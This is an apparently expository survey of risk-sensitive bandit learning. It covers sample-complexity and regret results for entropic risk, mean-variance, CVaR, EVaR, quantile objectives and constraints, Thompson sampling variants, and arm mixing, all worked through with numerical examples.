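The range of the total reward grows with the number of steps in a decision. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) studies a learner that plays episodes of H steps. At each step, the learner sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with unknown probabilities. It must find a policy (a rule for which action to take in each state at each step) whose total reward has an entropic value within ε of the best.

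They prove that for small ε some problems require a number of episodes proportional to at least

(states × actions × steps) × e^(zG) / (z²ε²) × log(1/δ),

where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode, which is at most H. In their hard example for a risk-averse learner, failure has a probability of about e^(−zH), and one action at one place and time makes it slightly less likely. The example behaves like a bandit problem with one arm for every combination of time, state and action. The learner has to see the rare failures often enough to find the right combination, even though almost every episode goes well. As z approaches 0, the exponential growth disappears, and the bound grows only as H³.

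Earlier work by Mortensen and Talebi, in a slightly different setting, left a gap between a lower bound that grows as e^(zH) and an upper bound that grows as e^(2zH). At zH = 10, these factors are about 22,000 and 485 million. Essakine and Vernade attribute the excess to loose error estimates for exponential utilities. Their algorithm works with the exponential of the value throughout, and for a risk-averse learner it matches the new lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The remaining exponential growth comes from the objective, so no algorithm can remove it in general.

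### Variance and variance limits

Variance is also a mean, but of pairs of rewards. If X and X′ are two independent rewards from the same arm, the average of (X − X′)²/2 is the variance. For arm B, one draw of −10 and one of 6 occur together with probability 0.064 and contribute 8.2 to its variance of 11.16. A learner that wants the best mean-variance score can therefore pull arms in pairs, compute

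(X + X′)/2 − λ(X − X′)²/2

for each pair, and use any algorithm that finds the highest mean.

Scoring pairs of rewards gives the right answer but generally not with the fewest pulls, because the learner compares each reward with only one other. An algorithm designed for arbitrary scores also has to rule out distributions of scores that no pair of independent rewards could produce. The band rule works for mean-variance because the objective is continuous on bounded rewards, but no published algorithm seems to match the lower bound exactly.

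More is known about a related problem, finding the arm with the highest mean among those whose variance is within a limit. This objective can be written as a single functional that equals an arm's mean if its variance is within the limit and −∞ otherwise. The functional jumps at the limit, so a learner can't reliably judge an arm whose variance is exactly at the limit. Hou, Tan and Zhong (2022) therefore assume in *Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification* that the best permitted arm has variance strictly below the limit.

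The VA-LUCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each arm's mean and another for its variance. It stops sampling an arm once the whole variance interval is above the variance limit. Among the remaining arms, it samples the one with the highest estimated mean and, if their intervals for the mean overlap, the other arm whose mean could be highest. The algorithm stops when no arm that might meet the variance limit could have a higher mean than the best arm that certainly meets it, or when it has ruled out every arm. Checking means and variances together takes fewer pulls than first finding all the arms that meet the limit and then comparing their means.

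The difficulty depends on what the learner has to establish about each arm. Let the mean gap be the difference from the best permitted arm's mean (for that arm itself, its lead over the next-highest mean below it), and let the variance gap be the distance from the limit. The measure of difficulty, H_VA, adds up one term per arm:

| Type of arm | What the learner must establish | Term in H_VA |
|---|---|---|
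| Best permitted arm | Its variance is within the limit and its mean is highest | 1 / min(mean gap/2, variance gap)² |
| Other permitted arm | Its mean is lower | 1 / (mean gap/2)² |
| Forbidden arm with a mean at least as high | Its variance is too high | 1 / (variance gap)² |
| Forbidden arm with a lower mean | Either fact | 1 / max(mean gap/2, variance gap)² |

Suppose the variance limit is 0.1 and the best permitted arm has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. Another permitted arm has a mean of 0.4. Two arms are forbidden, one with a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.12, the other with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.15. The terms for the four arms, in that order, are 400, 400, 2,500 and 44. About three quarters of the difficulty comes from the arm with a mean of 0.7, which has the highest mean but a variance just over the limit.

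With probability at least 1 − δ, VA-LUCB finishes within 304 × H_VA log(H_VA/δ) steps of one or two pulls each. Hou and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to H_VA log(1/δ), so the algorithm is optimal up to a constant and a logarithm of H_VA. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 2,400, but experiments suggest that 304 is much larger than necessary, since 3 was usually enough. In the riskiest test, where five forbidden arms had higher means than any permitted arm, VA-LUCB used about 32% fewer pulls than an algorithm adapted from work on quantile limits, even though that algorithm had to be given the gaps in advance.

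### Why one projection is harder than the other

CVaR, EVaR and mean-variance have a common structure. Each is the largest value of a simpler expression over one adjustable number:

- **Mean-variance:** the mean of X − λ(X − c)², with the best choice of c.
- **CVaR at τ:** the mean of x − max(x − X, 0)/τ, with the best choice of x.
- **EVaR:** −(log(the mean of e^(−zX)) + ρ)/z, with the best choice of z > 0, where ρ is the permitted KL divergence.

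To rule out rivals, the learner has to calculate the smallest change that would make the best arm look worse and a challenger look better. An arm's value is at most v only if the expression is at most v for every choice of the adjustable number. Each of these conditions limits the average of some function of the reward, so any mixture of two distributions that satisfy them all also satisfies them. The set of permitted rivals is therefore convex, and a search that keeps moving to closer rivals ends at the closest one.

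An arm's value is at least v if the expression reaches v for at least one choice of the number. If two distributions reach v with different choices, their mixture may not reach it with any. For example, an arm that always pays 2 has a CVaR of 2 at τ = 0.1, and so does an arm that pays 0 with probability 0.08 and 10 otherwise. An equal mixture of the two pays 0 with probability 0.04 and 2 with probability 0.5, so its CVaR is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 2)/0.1 = 1.2. Finding the closest distribution that makes a challenger look better is therefore a non-convex problem, and a search can get stuck at a distribution that is not the closest. Fixing the number makes the problem convex, so one can solve it for each fixed value and search over those values for the closest distribution.

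### CVaR and mean-CVaR

Agrawal and colleagues adapted track-and-stop to CVaR and to weighted sums of the mean and CVaR. The learner must know a bound on the average of |reward|^p for some p above 1. An arm's estimated distribution may violate this bound even when its true distribution satisfies it, so the algorithm replaces each estimate with the nearest distribution that satisfies the bound before solving the game.

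The closest rival changes the probabilities of rewards the arm can already give, and adds at most two new values if it makes the arm look worse, or one if it makes it look better. This reduces a search over all distributions to a search over a few numbers. The search over x for the non-convex problem can still have false minima, but in practice these disappeared once the learner had enough samples. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used a quick heuristic and found no effect on the error probability.

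The algorithm stops when the evidence exceeds

log((K − 1)/δ) + 5 log(n + 1) + 2,

where n is the number of pulls so far. It errs with probability at most δ, and its average number of pulls matches the lower bound as δ tends to 0. The same holds for the mean-CVaR objective.

In a test with three heavy-tailed arms, 1/V was 49.7, which makes the problem about as hard as choosing between A and B by CVaR when the learner knows the range of the rewards. The average number of pulls over 1,000 runs was close to the lower bound, especially after adjusting for the extra terms in the threshold. That adjustment is large at ordinary error probabilities. For A and B at δ = 0.05, the same threshold would stop the algorithm after about 2,200 pulls if the samples matched the true probabilities, against a lower bound of 140. Those 2,200 pulls are still only about a twentieth of what the band rule uses.

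Computation is also slow. The work at each step grows with the number of rewards seen, so total running time grows with the square of that number. Updating the shares only at widely spaced times makes the running time almost proportional to the number of pulls, but the number of pulls then matches the lower bound only up to a constant factor.

### EVaR

Ahmadipour and Garivier contrast EVaR with entropic risk. Both are worst-case means, but entropic risk allows any distribution and penalises its divergence from the arm's own, whereas EVaR allows only distributions whose divergence is at most a fixed limit ρ. In EVaR, the aversion z therefore comes from an optimisation that differs from arm to arm, rather than being given in advance, so no single transformation of the rewards turns EVaR into a mean.

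With ρ = log(1/τ), EVaR is comparable with CVaR at level τ and never exceeds it. At τ = 0.1, both are 3 for arm A, but for arm B, EVaR is about −7.7 and CVaR is −2.8. Under CVaR, the probability of the −10 outcome can increase at most tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.4, whereas the worst distribution under EVaR raises it to about 0.84.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Ahmadipour and Garivier prove that EVaR is continuous and that track-and-stop matches the lower bound as δ tends to 0. The non-convex projection is the easier one to compute here. An arm's EVaR is at least v if some z > 0 satisfies

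the mean of e^(−zX) ≤ e^(−ρ − zv),

so the learner can search over z and solve a simple problem with one constraint each time. The convex projection would need a constraint for every z. They avoid this by searching for two distributions together: the rival itself, and a second distribution within divergence ρ of the rival whose mean is at most v.

The restriction to bounded rewards matters more for EVaR than for CVaR. If the probability of a loss falls only as a power of its size, the mean of e^(−zX) is infinite for every z > 0 and the arm's EVaR is −∞. CVaR can still rank such arms if their average losses are finite. Extending the EVaR result to unbounded rewards would therefore require assuming that extreme losses become exponentially rare.

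### Towards a general theorem

These functionals share a structure, so one proof might cover many of them, but some would need a harder search. A spectral risk measure that averages CVaR at several levels has a separate adjustable number for each level. With levels 0.05 and 0.5, for example, the learner would have to search over two numbers to make a challenger look better, and a continuous range of levels would require a search over a whole function.

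Shortfall risk looks easier because both projections are convex. An arm's value is at least v exactly when its average penalty for rewards below v is within the set limit, so each projection bounds the average of one known function of the reward.

Tan and colleagues called for a unified treatment of risk measures in 2022. In 2025, Ahmadipour and Garivier still listed a common framework for coherent risk measures as future work. Chang's 2026 theorem covers many continuous functionals but concerns regret. As of early December 2026, no published theorem appears to give a matching algorithm for continuous functionals in general.

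In the table, a matching algorithm is one whose average number of pulls reaches the fixed-confidence lower bound as δ tends to 0.

| Functional | Rewards | Can a learner find the best arm? | Matching algorithm | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | One-parameter exponential family | Yes | Garivier and Kaufmann | Equally sharp guarantees at ordinary δ |
| Expected utility, entropic risk at fixed aversion | Known bounded range | Yes | Yes, through transformed rewards | A way round the exponential cost of high aversion, which is impossible in general |
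| Mean-variance | Between 0 and 1 | Yes | None found | The exact constant |
| Highest mean within a variance limit | Between 0 and 1, with no arm on the limit | Yes | Hou and colleagues, up to a constant and a logarithm | The exact constant |
| Quantile | Any, if the level gap is positive | Yes | Agrawal and colleagues | A smaller threshold at ordinary δ |
| CVaR, mean-CVaR | Known bound on a moment above the first | Yes | Agrawal and colleagues | A safe way to choose the bound, and faster computation |
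| EVaR | Between 0 and 1 | Yes | Ahmadipour and Garivier | Unbounded rewards with light tails |
| Spectral and shortfall risk | Between 0 and 1 | Yes, under mild conditions on the weights or penalty | None found | A proof that track-and-stop matches the bound |
| Prospect-theory value | Between 0 and 1 | Yes, if the weights and utilities are continuous | None found | A method for computing the closest rival |
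| Entropy | Known finite set of values | Yes, but not if the number of values is unlimited | None found | The exact constant |
| Any other continuous functional | Between 0 and 1 | Yes, by the band rule | None found | A general theorem |

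## Does a quantile objective still make sense when rewards add up over many rounds?

An arm's τ-quantile describes the reward from a single pull. When rewards add up over many rounds, the τ-quantile of the total reward may matter more, and the two objectives can lead to different choices of arm.

Suppose arms E and F both have normally distributed rewards. E has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and F has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 3. The 0.05-quantile of a normal distribution is its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, which is −0.645 for E and −3.735 for F. A cautious learner with one round to play should choose E.

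The total from n independent pulls of one arm is also normal. Its mean is n times the arm's mean μ, but its standard deviation is only √n times the arm's standard deviation σ, because good and bad rounds partly cancel out. The 0.05-quantile of the total is therefore

nμ − 1.645σ√n.

Over 1,000 rounds, the quantile of the total reward is about 948 for E and 1,044 for F, so F is now the better choice. Compared with E, F's higher mean raises the quantile by 0.2n over n rounds, while its larger spread lowers it by 3.29√n. The first effect is larger once n reaches 271.

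Dividing the formula for 1,000 rounds by 1,000 gives μ − 0.052σ per round. This ranks normal arms in the same order as the quantile of a single reward at a level of about 0.48, which is almost the same as ranking them by their means. More generally, if two arms have finite variances and different means, the arm with the higher mean has the higher quantile of total reward at any fixed level strictly between 0 and 1, given enough rounds.

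Repetition can also make a risky arm less attractive. The altered arm B pays −1000 with probability 0.04, 2 with probability 0.16 and 6 with probability 0.8. The table compares the 0.1-quantile of its total reward with that of an arm that always pays 1.9.

| Rounds | Chance of at least one loss of 1000 | Altered arm B | Sure 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.115 | −988 | 5.7 |

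Over one or two rounds, the loss is too rare to affect the 0.1-quantile of the total reward. Over three rounds, it is likely enough to lower that quantile, so a learner who judges the arm by its total reward avoids it, while one who judges each round separately keeps choosing it.

### Plans that depend on the running total

When the objective is a quantile of the total reward, the best plan may be to choose each arm based on the rewards so far. Suppose one arm always pays 1, another pays 0, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the learner wants the highest median total over two rounds. The median is 3 if the learner plays the risky arm twice or each arm once, and 2 if it plays the safe arm twice. But the learner can also play the risky arm first, then play it again if the first reward was 2 and switch to the safe arm otherwise. Its total is then at least 4 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 =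 5/9, so the median is 4.

The learner must therefore track its running total as well as its estimates of the arms. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) studies the harder problem in which each action also changes the learner's situation, and the learner doesn't know the probabilities of these changes. An earlier method for known probabilities works backwards from the last step and keeps a value for every pair of situation and quantile level. The 2026 paper smooths the quantile, gradually reduces the smoothing, and proves that the regret per episode, measured with the exact quantile of the total reward, tends to zero.

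A learner that maximizes a quantile of its total reward can also switch arms without learning anything new about them. With 1,000 rounds to play, a learner that must choose one arm for the rest of the game picks F. If it decides again in the same way with 270 rounds left, it picks E.

A nested objective avoids this inconsistency. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to plan several moves ahead. The calculation works backwards from the last step, each time taking the CVaR of the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The result differs from the CVaR of the total. For a bandit with independent rounds and no discounting, it is the CVaR of one pull times the number of rounds. At τ = 0.05 over 1,000 rounds, that gives −1,063 for E and −4,988 for F, whereas the CVaRs of the totals are about 935 and 1,004. The nested objective is consistent because, under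 it, a good round cannot make up for a bad one, but this also makes it far too pessimistic for a learner that keeps the sum.

### When each round counts by itself

Good rounds can't make up for bad ones if they happen to different people. Rivera Cardoso and Xu (2018), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit*, imagine a doctor who learns the right dose of a new drug while treating one patient after another. The best dose for the average patient might seriously harm 5% of patients, and good results for the others don't undo that harm. If E and F were treatments, F's higher total would not help the one patient in twenty whose result is below −3.735.

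The other case is a bad round from which the learner can't recover, such as a crash or a bankruptcy. The risk in each round then matters, but a quantile at an ordinary level doesn't control it. A result with probability 0.05 in each round has a 99.4% chance of happening at least once in 100 rounds. To limit that chance to 5%, the learner would have to keep the probability in each round to about 0.0005.

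Some decisions fall between the two. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, by Vakili and Zhao, contrasts an investor in a security, who dislikes fluctuations along the way, with a retirement saver, who cares mainly about the final sum. In earlier work on the VaR of the total reward, they found policies whose regret over T rounds grows only as a power of log T.

### Competing definitions of regret

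The simplest definition of regret, given earlier, is the sum of the shortfalls of the individual pulls. Baudry and colleagues use it for CVaR and consider it easier to interpret than the risk of the whole sequence of rewards. The definition suits the doctor because every patient who receives an inferior treatment adds the same amount to the regret.

Sani and colleagues instead compute the mean-variance of the rewards that the learner actually collects, and compare it with what the best arm would have produced. This charges the learner for switching between arms with different means. If a learner gives a share w of its pulls to one of two arms, the variance of its rewards is approximately

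the average variance within the arms + w(1 − w) × (difference between the means)².

They call the second term exploration risk. Suppose one arm always pays 0, another always pays 1, and the only goal is low variance. Pulling either arm alone would give a variance of zero. The two arms therefore score equally, and their algorithm, which pulls the arm with the best plausible score, pulls both equally often. Its rewards then have a variance of 1/4 however many rounds it runs, yet its regret under the simpler definition would be zero.

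Vakili and Zhao point out that the best single arm is not the right benchmark here, because a player who knew all the distributions might still switch arms. Take a two-round game with a safe arm that always pays 1 and a risky arm that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. Let the score be the sum of the rewards minus 0.4 times the sum of their squared deviations from their own average. Playing the safe arm twice scores 2, and playing the risky arm twice scores 2.1 on average. Playing the risky arm first, then the safe arm after a 0 or the risky arm again after a 3, scores 2.2 on average. A reward of 1 is closer to 0 than to 3, so the safe arm reduces the variance more after a 0.

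The best switching policy is generally too complicated to calculate, but Vakili and Zhao prove that it beats the best single arm by too little to change how fast regret grows. For any fixed set of arms, the smallest possible regret grows as log T, just as it does when the objective is the mean. In the worst case over all sets of arms, it grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000 after a million rounds, so penalizing variability makes the hardest problems considerably harder.

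Cassel and colleagues study such objectives in general by applying a functional to the distribution of the rewards collected over the whole game. They give conditions under which a player who knows the arms' reward distributions loses little by always pulling the same arm. Under these conditions, an algorithm can use upper confidence bounds as it would for means, pulling the arm with the highest plausible value in each round.

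A quantile objective can also be defined on the regret, which varies from one run of an algorithm to the next. An algorithm with low average regret may still fail badly in a few runs. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2025) derives lower bounds on a chosen quantile of the regret and applies them to two arms with normally distributed rewards. The arms can still be ranked by their means, so this objective controls the risk of learning badly rather than the risk in the rewards.

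### Risk that comes from the sample

A learner that chooses an arm from data faces two kinds of bad luck, since the data may mislead it and the chosen arm may then give a poor reward. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, separate the two for CVaR. They compute the CVaR over everything that is random, including the sample, and divide the shortfall against a player who knows the distributions into two parts:

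- the average shortfall in CVaR of the chosen action, with the sample taken as given
- a sample-risk premium, which is the additional tail risk caused by choosing different actions on different samples.

For the mean, the second part is always zero. Their example shows that for CVaR it can be the whole of the regret. Written as rewards, one action always gives −1, and the other gives 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 with probability 1/4. At τ = 0.5 both have a CVaR of −1, so neither is a mistake. Now let the learner look at one past outcome of the risky action, and choose the safe action if that outcome was bad and the risky one otherwise. Its reward is then −2 with probability 3/16, −1 with probability 4/16 and 0 with probability 9/16. The worst half of these cases has an average of

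(3/16 × (−2) + 4/16 × (−1) + 1/16 × 0) / 0.5 = −1.25.

The premium is 0.25, even though every choice the learner can make is optimal. It arises because the worst half of all cases contains more of the risky action's −2s than its 0s. If the same action were always chosen, its bad outcomes could not be singled out in this way.

The premium matters most for continuous choices, such as how much stock a shop should order. With n past observations, the error in such a choice is typically of order 1/√n. Under smoothness conditions, both parts of the regret shrink as 1/n. But if a lump of probability sits exactly at the edge of the tail and moves with the choice, the premium shrinks only as 1/√n and makes up most of the regret. The premium accounts for 74% to 97% of the regret in Besbes and Rieger's numerical examples. It should disappear much faster in a bandit problem with a few arms and one clearly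 best arm, because a learner with enough data almost always chooses the same arm.

### Thompson sampling for risk objectives

Thompson's 1933 method for bandits randomly draws a plausible version of each arm, based on the data so far, and pulls the arm that looks best in that draw. The draws for a rarely pulled arm vary widely, so the arm sometimes looks best and gets pulled again. As data accumulate, the draws vary less and the learner concentrates on the best arm.

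Baudry and colleagues adapted the method to CVaR. For rewards with a known upper bound, their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each arm, list all the rewards seen so far and add the upper bound to the list as one extra reward.
2. Give the entries random positive weights that add up to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely.
3. Compute the CVaR of the list, with the weights as probabilities.
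4. Pull the arm with the highest result, and add the new reward to its list.

Suppose an arm has given rewards of 3 and 5 and can't exceed 10. If the random weights on 3, 5 and 10 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its CVaR at 0.5 is (0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.5 = 4.2. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the CVaR is 3. Including the maximum of 10 keeps an arm with a few unlucky early rewards from looking hopeless.

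The regret of this algorithm is the lowest possible in the long run. Any algorithm that does well on every problem must pull each inferior arm at least about

log T / KL_inf

times in T rounds, where KL_inf is the smallest KL divergence from that arm to one as good as the best. Unlike best-arm identification, this bound doesn't involve the possibility that the best arm is worse than it looks, because the learner pulls that arm most of the time anyway. Baudry and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches the bound for continuous bounded rewards, and that a variant does so when rewards come from a known finite set. In simulations of maize planting, both did better than algorithms based on upper confidence bounds, whose margins for error were wider than necessary. Zhu and Tan (2020), in *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits*, had developed the same approach for mean-variance.

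The same four steps work if the learner replaces CVaR with any other functional in step 3. Chang and Tan proposed this generalization in 2022 but could not prove that it was optimal, because the number of random weights grows with the data and their error bounds grew too fast with that number. Chang solved the problem in 2026 with a proof that groups nearby rewards into a fixed number of bins, so that the number of weights that matter stops growing. A second version of the algorithm needs no upper bound on rewards and starts by pulling every arm once.

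The theorem requires a single best arm, as well as the bounded densities, light tails and continuous functional mentioned earlier. Besides CVaR and mean-variance, it covers entropic risk and the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. No earlier algorithm had such a guarantee for the Sharpe ratio without assuming a particular family of distributions. The theorem does not cover arms with only a few possible rewards, such as A and B, because their reward distributions have no density.

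### Do quantiles meet the condition?

Quantiles are not continuous, as arm B showed earlier at τ = 0.2. Bounding the density doesn't change that. Suppose an arm's reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 with probability 0.2, and evenly between 2 and 3 with probability 0.8. Its density never exceeds 0.8, and its 0.2-quantile is 1. Moving a tiny amount of probability from the lower range to the upper one raises the 0.2-quantile to just above 2. A bounded density prevents probability from concentrating at a single value, but it still allows gaps between ranges, and a quantile can jump across a gap. Chang includes weighted averages of an arm's quantiles if the weights accumulate continuously from level 0 to level 1. A single quantile doesn't meet this condition because it puts all the weight on one level.

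The algorithm still runs with a quantile, and there is reason to expect it to work. An arm's score reaches x exactly when the random weights on its rewards below x add up to less than τ. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the learner has pulled arm B 100 times and seen 20 rewards below 3. The weights on those 20 rewards add up to less than 0.1 with probability about 0.002, so B looks better than A about once in 500 rounds. As the number of pulls grows, this probability falls exponentially at the rate d(0.2, 0.1) = 0.044, which is also the KL_inf for raising B's quantile to 3. At that rate, 10,000 rounds would require about 207 pulls of B, which agrees with the lower bound.

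This calculation ignores runs in which the best arm happens to give low rewards early on, so it is not a proof. Any theorem for quantiles would also need to exclude arms whose level gap is zero. The most natural replacement for continuity would be to require that the CDF rises steadily through τ, at least for arms that could be confused with the best.

### Can mixing arms help?

A learner can also pull arms at random with fixed probabilities. If it pulls A with probability w and B otherwise, the CDF of its reward is w times A's CDF plus 1 − w times B's. Dividing a stake between two investments instead averages the rewards themselves.

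No mixture of arms has a higher τ-quantile than the best single arm. Let q be the highest τ-quantile among the arms. Every arm's τ-quantile is at most q, so every arm's CDF is at least τ at q. The mixture's CDF at q is a weighted average of the arms' CDFs there, so it is also at least τ, and the mixture's τ-quantile is at most q. By a similar argument, the mixture's τ-quantile is never below the lowest τ-quantile among the arms.

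But a mixture can be as good as the best arm. At τ = 0.1, A's quantile is 3 and B's is 2. If the learner pulls A slightly more than half of the time, the chance of a reward below 3 is slightly less than 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the mixture's quantile is still 3. A learner judged by the quantile of all its rewards together could therefore pull B in almost half of its rounds without penalty, although B gives −10 in one pull out of 25. Judged pull by pull, the learner would incur a regret of 1 each time it pulled B, so this is the measure that protects patients when each round is a patient.

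A mixture's CVaR is at most the weighted average of the arms' CVaRs, so the sample-risk premium is never negative. If a quantile replaces CVaR, the premium can be negative. In Besbes and Rieger's example, the 0.5-quantile is −1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one. Their weighted average is −0.25, but the mixture's 0.5-quantile is 0. As with CVaR, mixtures don't help with mean-variance, because switching between arms with different means only adds variance.

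Some other objectives require mixing arms. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two independent rewards. For an arm that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, it equals p(1 − p). Arms with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 each have a Gini deviation of 0.09, but pulling them equally often gives a reward of 1 half the time, which raises the Gini deviation to 0.25. A learner maximizing Gini deviation should therefore never settle on one arm.

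Few people want more spread for its own sake, but the longer version of the paper, *Preference-centric Bandits* (2025), suggests some possible exceptions. Security patrols need to be unpredictable, and some traders profit from large price movements in either direction. If an algorithm settles on one arm in such a problem, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Tatlı and colleagues instead estimate the arms' CDFs, calculate the best proportions of pulls on a grid, and choose each pull to keep the actual proportions close to them.

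Their general result concerns distortion functionals, which for rewards of zero or more have the form

the integral over x ≥ 0 of h(probability that the reward exceeds x).

With h(u) = u this is the mean, and with h(u) = u(1 − u) it is Gini deviation. If h is convex, as it is for CVaR, some single arm is always at least as good as every mixture, because h of an average is at most the average of h. If h is strictly concave, a mixture is better in at least one problem. The average of an arm's best outcomes, which would suit an optimist, has a concave h, and a mixture can be better on this measure too. For example, if the losses of 0, 1 and 2 in Besbes and Rieger's example were rewards, each arm's best half would average 1 and the mixture's would average 1.25.

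For a quantile, h jumps from 0 to 1 at 1 − τ, so it is neither convex nor concave. The result of Tatlı and colleagues therefore doesn't apply, but the direct proof above shows that a quantile maximiser can settle on one arm.

### Weighted probabilities

Cumulative prospect theory distorts probabilities to describe how people actually choose. *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (Dey, Bhore and Ghosh, 2026) applies it to two health policies. One saves 200 lives for certain, and the other saves 600 with probability 0.35 and none otherwise. The second saves 210 on average, but most people prefer the first. A standard weighting function, with its parameter set to 0.5, turns the probability of 0.35 into a weight of 0.303. The theory therefore values the risky policy at 0.303 × 600 ≈ 182 lives, less than the 200 saved for certain.

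The same function turns a probability of 0.01 into a weight of about 0.083, so people who weight probabilities this way fear rare disasters and also like lotteries.

Dey and colleagues conclude that maximising the mean conflicts with people's ethical preferences. The example supports only the weaker conclusion that people don't choose by the mean. A health authority that faced many independent outbreaks would save more lives in the long run with the risky policy. After about 2,200 outbreaks, even the 0.05-quantile of total lives saved would be higher for that policy. Fitting a weighting function to people's choices doesn't settle whether the authority should look at the total or at each outbreak by itself, which is the question that separated E from F.

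Under the assumptions of Dey and colleagues, regret with weighted probabilities grows at the same rate as for the ordinary mean, apart from logarithmic factors. Their learner chooses from a continuous range of actions, and each reward is an unknown mean plus noise whose distribution the learner knows. It keeps all the mean functions that fit the data reasonably well and picks the action with the highest weighted value under any of them. The growth rate is the same because changing an action's mean changes its weighted value by at most twice as much.

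Most of the difficulty of risk-sensitive learning is in estimating the shape of the distribution, which the learner here knows in advance. When it must also learn the noise distribution, the regret bound gains an additional term. Known noise simplifies the problem further for quantiles, because an action's τ-quantile is its mean plus the known τ-quantile of its noise, so the learner needs to estimate only the means.

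## Should the quantile be the objective or a constraint, and at what level?

A learner can use the quantile as a constraint rather than an objective, choosing the arm with the highest mean among those whose τ-quantile is at least some minimum β. The reward of any such arm falls below β with probability at most τ.

Arm A of the running example gives a reward of 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and arm B gives −10, 2 or 6 with probabilities 0.04, 0.16 and 0.8. Their 0.1-quantiles are 3 and 2, and their means are 4 and 4.72. A learner that maximises the 0.1-quantile always chooses A. If the quantile is a constraint instead, the choice depends on β.

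| Minimum 0.1-quantile, β | Acceptable arms | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | A and B | B |
| Above 2, up to 3 | A | A |
| Above 3 | None | None |

A constraint suits someone who wants the quantile to reach a certain level but doesn't value raising it further. Suppose one arm always pays 3, and another pays 2.9 with probability 0.1 and 100 otherwise. Maximising the 0.1-quantile selects the first arm, which raises the quantile by 0.1 but lowers the mean from about 90 to 3. If the constraint only requires a 0.1-quantile of at least β = 2.5, both arms satisfy it, and the learner chooses the second for its higher mean.

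Maximising the mean under a quantile constraint also gives some protection against losses too rare to affect the quantile. When B's worst reward is −1000, a quantile maximiser still prefers B to a sure 1.9. With β = 1.5, both arms meet the constraint, but B's mean is now −34.88, so the learner chooses the sure 1.9. A large enough upside removes this protection. Raising B's best reward from 6 to 60 lifts its mean to 8.32, and the learner then chooses B despite its 4% chance of losing 1000.

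A constraint has a sharp cutoff. If the minimum is 2, an arm with a quantile of 1.99 fails however high its mean. A weighted sum of mean and risk has no such cutoff, but the user has to say how much mean reward a unit of risk is worth, which many people would find harder than naming a minimum.

### Learning with a risk limit

*PAC Bandits with Risk Constraints* (David, Szörényi and colleagues, 2018) studies how to find the arm with the highest mean among those that meet a quantile limit. The user specifies the quantile level τ, the minimum quantile value β, the permitted error probability δ, and two tolerances. The tolerances let the algorithm return an arm that narrowly misses the limit or whose mean is slightly below the best.

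Checking the limit is easier than estimating a quantile, because the threshold is known and the learner only has to count how often rewards fall below it. To confirm that B meets β = 2 at τ = 0.1, for example, the learner has to distinguish a probability of 0.04 from one of 0.1, which takes at least about 120 pulls on average at δ = 0.05. Estimating the means is harder. Tan and colleagues note that the guarantee of David and colleagues requires tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Quantiles were attractive as an objective because they didn't need assumptions about the tails, so a learner loses that advantage by moving the quantile to the constraint.

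Hou and colleagues point out that a user who wants exactly the best acceptable arm has to set the tolerances below gaps that are unknown to the user. Their own method for variance limits needs no tolerances.

If every arm violates the constraint by more than the tolerance, the problem has no correct answer, and the learner needs a rule for that case. The algorithm of Hou and colleagues reports that no arm is acceptable. A learner that maximises a quantile always selects an arm, even when the highest quantile is disastrously low.

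Chang, Zhu and Tan (2020), in *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits*, give the learner a fallback. The user sets a CVaR level and the worst acceptable CVaR, and the arms are normal with unknown means and variances. Stated for rewards, each round runs as follows:

1. Draw a plausible mean and variance for each arm, based on the data so far.
2. Calculate each arm's CVaR from the draw.
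3. If at least one CVaR is acceptable, play the arm with the highest drawn mean among the acceptable ones.
4. Otherwise, play the arm with the highest drawn CVaR.

After the last round, the algorithm reports whether any arm appeared acceptable in its final draw. The earlier normal arms C, with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and D, with mean 7 and standard deviation 3, have CVaRs of about 2.94 and 0.81 at τ = 0.05. The learner should settle on D if the minimum CVaR is 0.5 and on C if it is 2. If the minimum is 4, the learner should settle on C and report that neither arm qualifies.

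Chang and colleagues measure regret separately for each kind of mistake. When the algorithm pulls an acceptable arm with a lower mean, the regret is the difference in means. When it pulls an unacceptable arm, the regret is the amount by which the arm's CVaR misses the limit. If no arm is acceptable, the regret for each pull is the difference between that arm's CVaR and the best CVaR. In their simulations, the algorithm often had much lower regret than an earlier one based on confidence bounds, and after about 1,000 rounds its final report was at least as reliable.

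However, their formula for the CVaR of a normal arm is wrong. It multiplies the mean by (1 − τ)/τ, which is 19 at τ = 0.05. The correct factor is 1, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome must change the CVaR by that amount. The procedure makes sense with the correct formula, but the published regret bounds are for a quantity that gives far too much weight to the mean.

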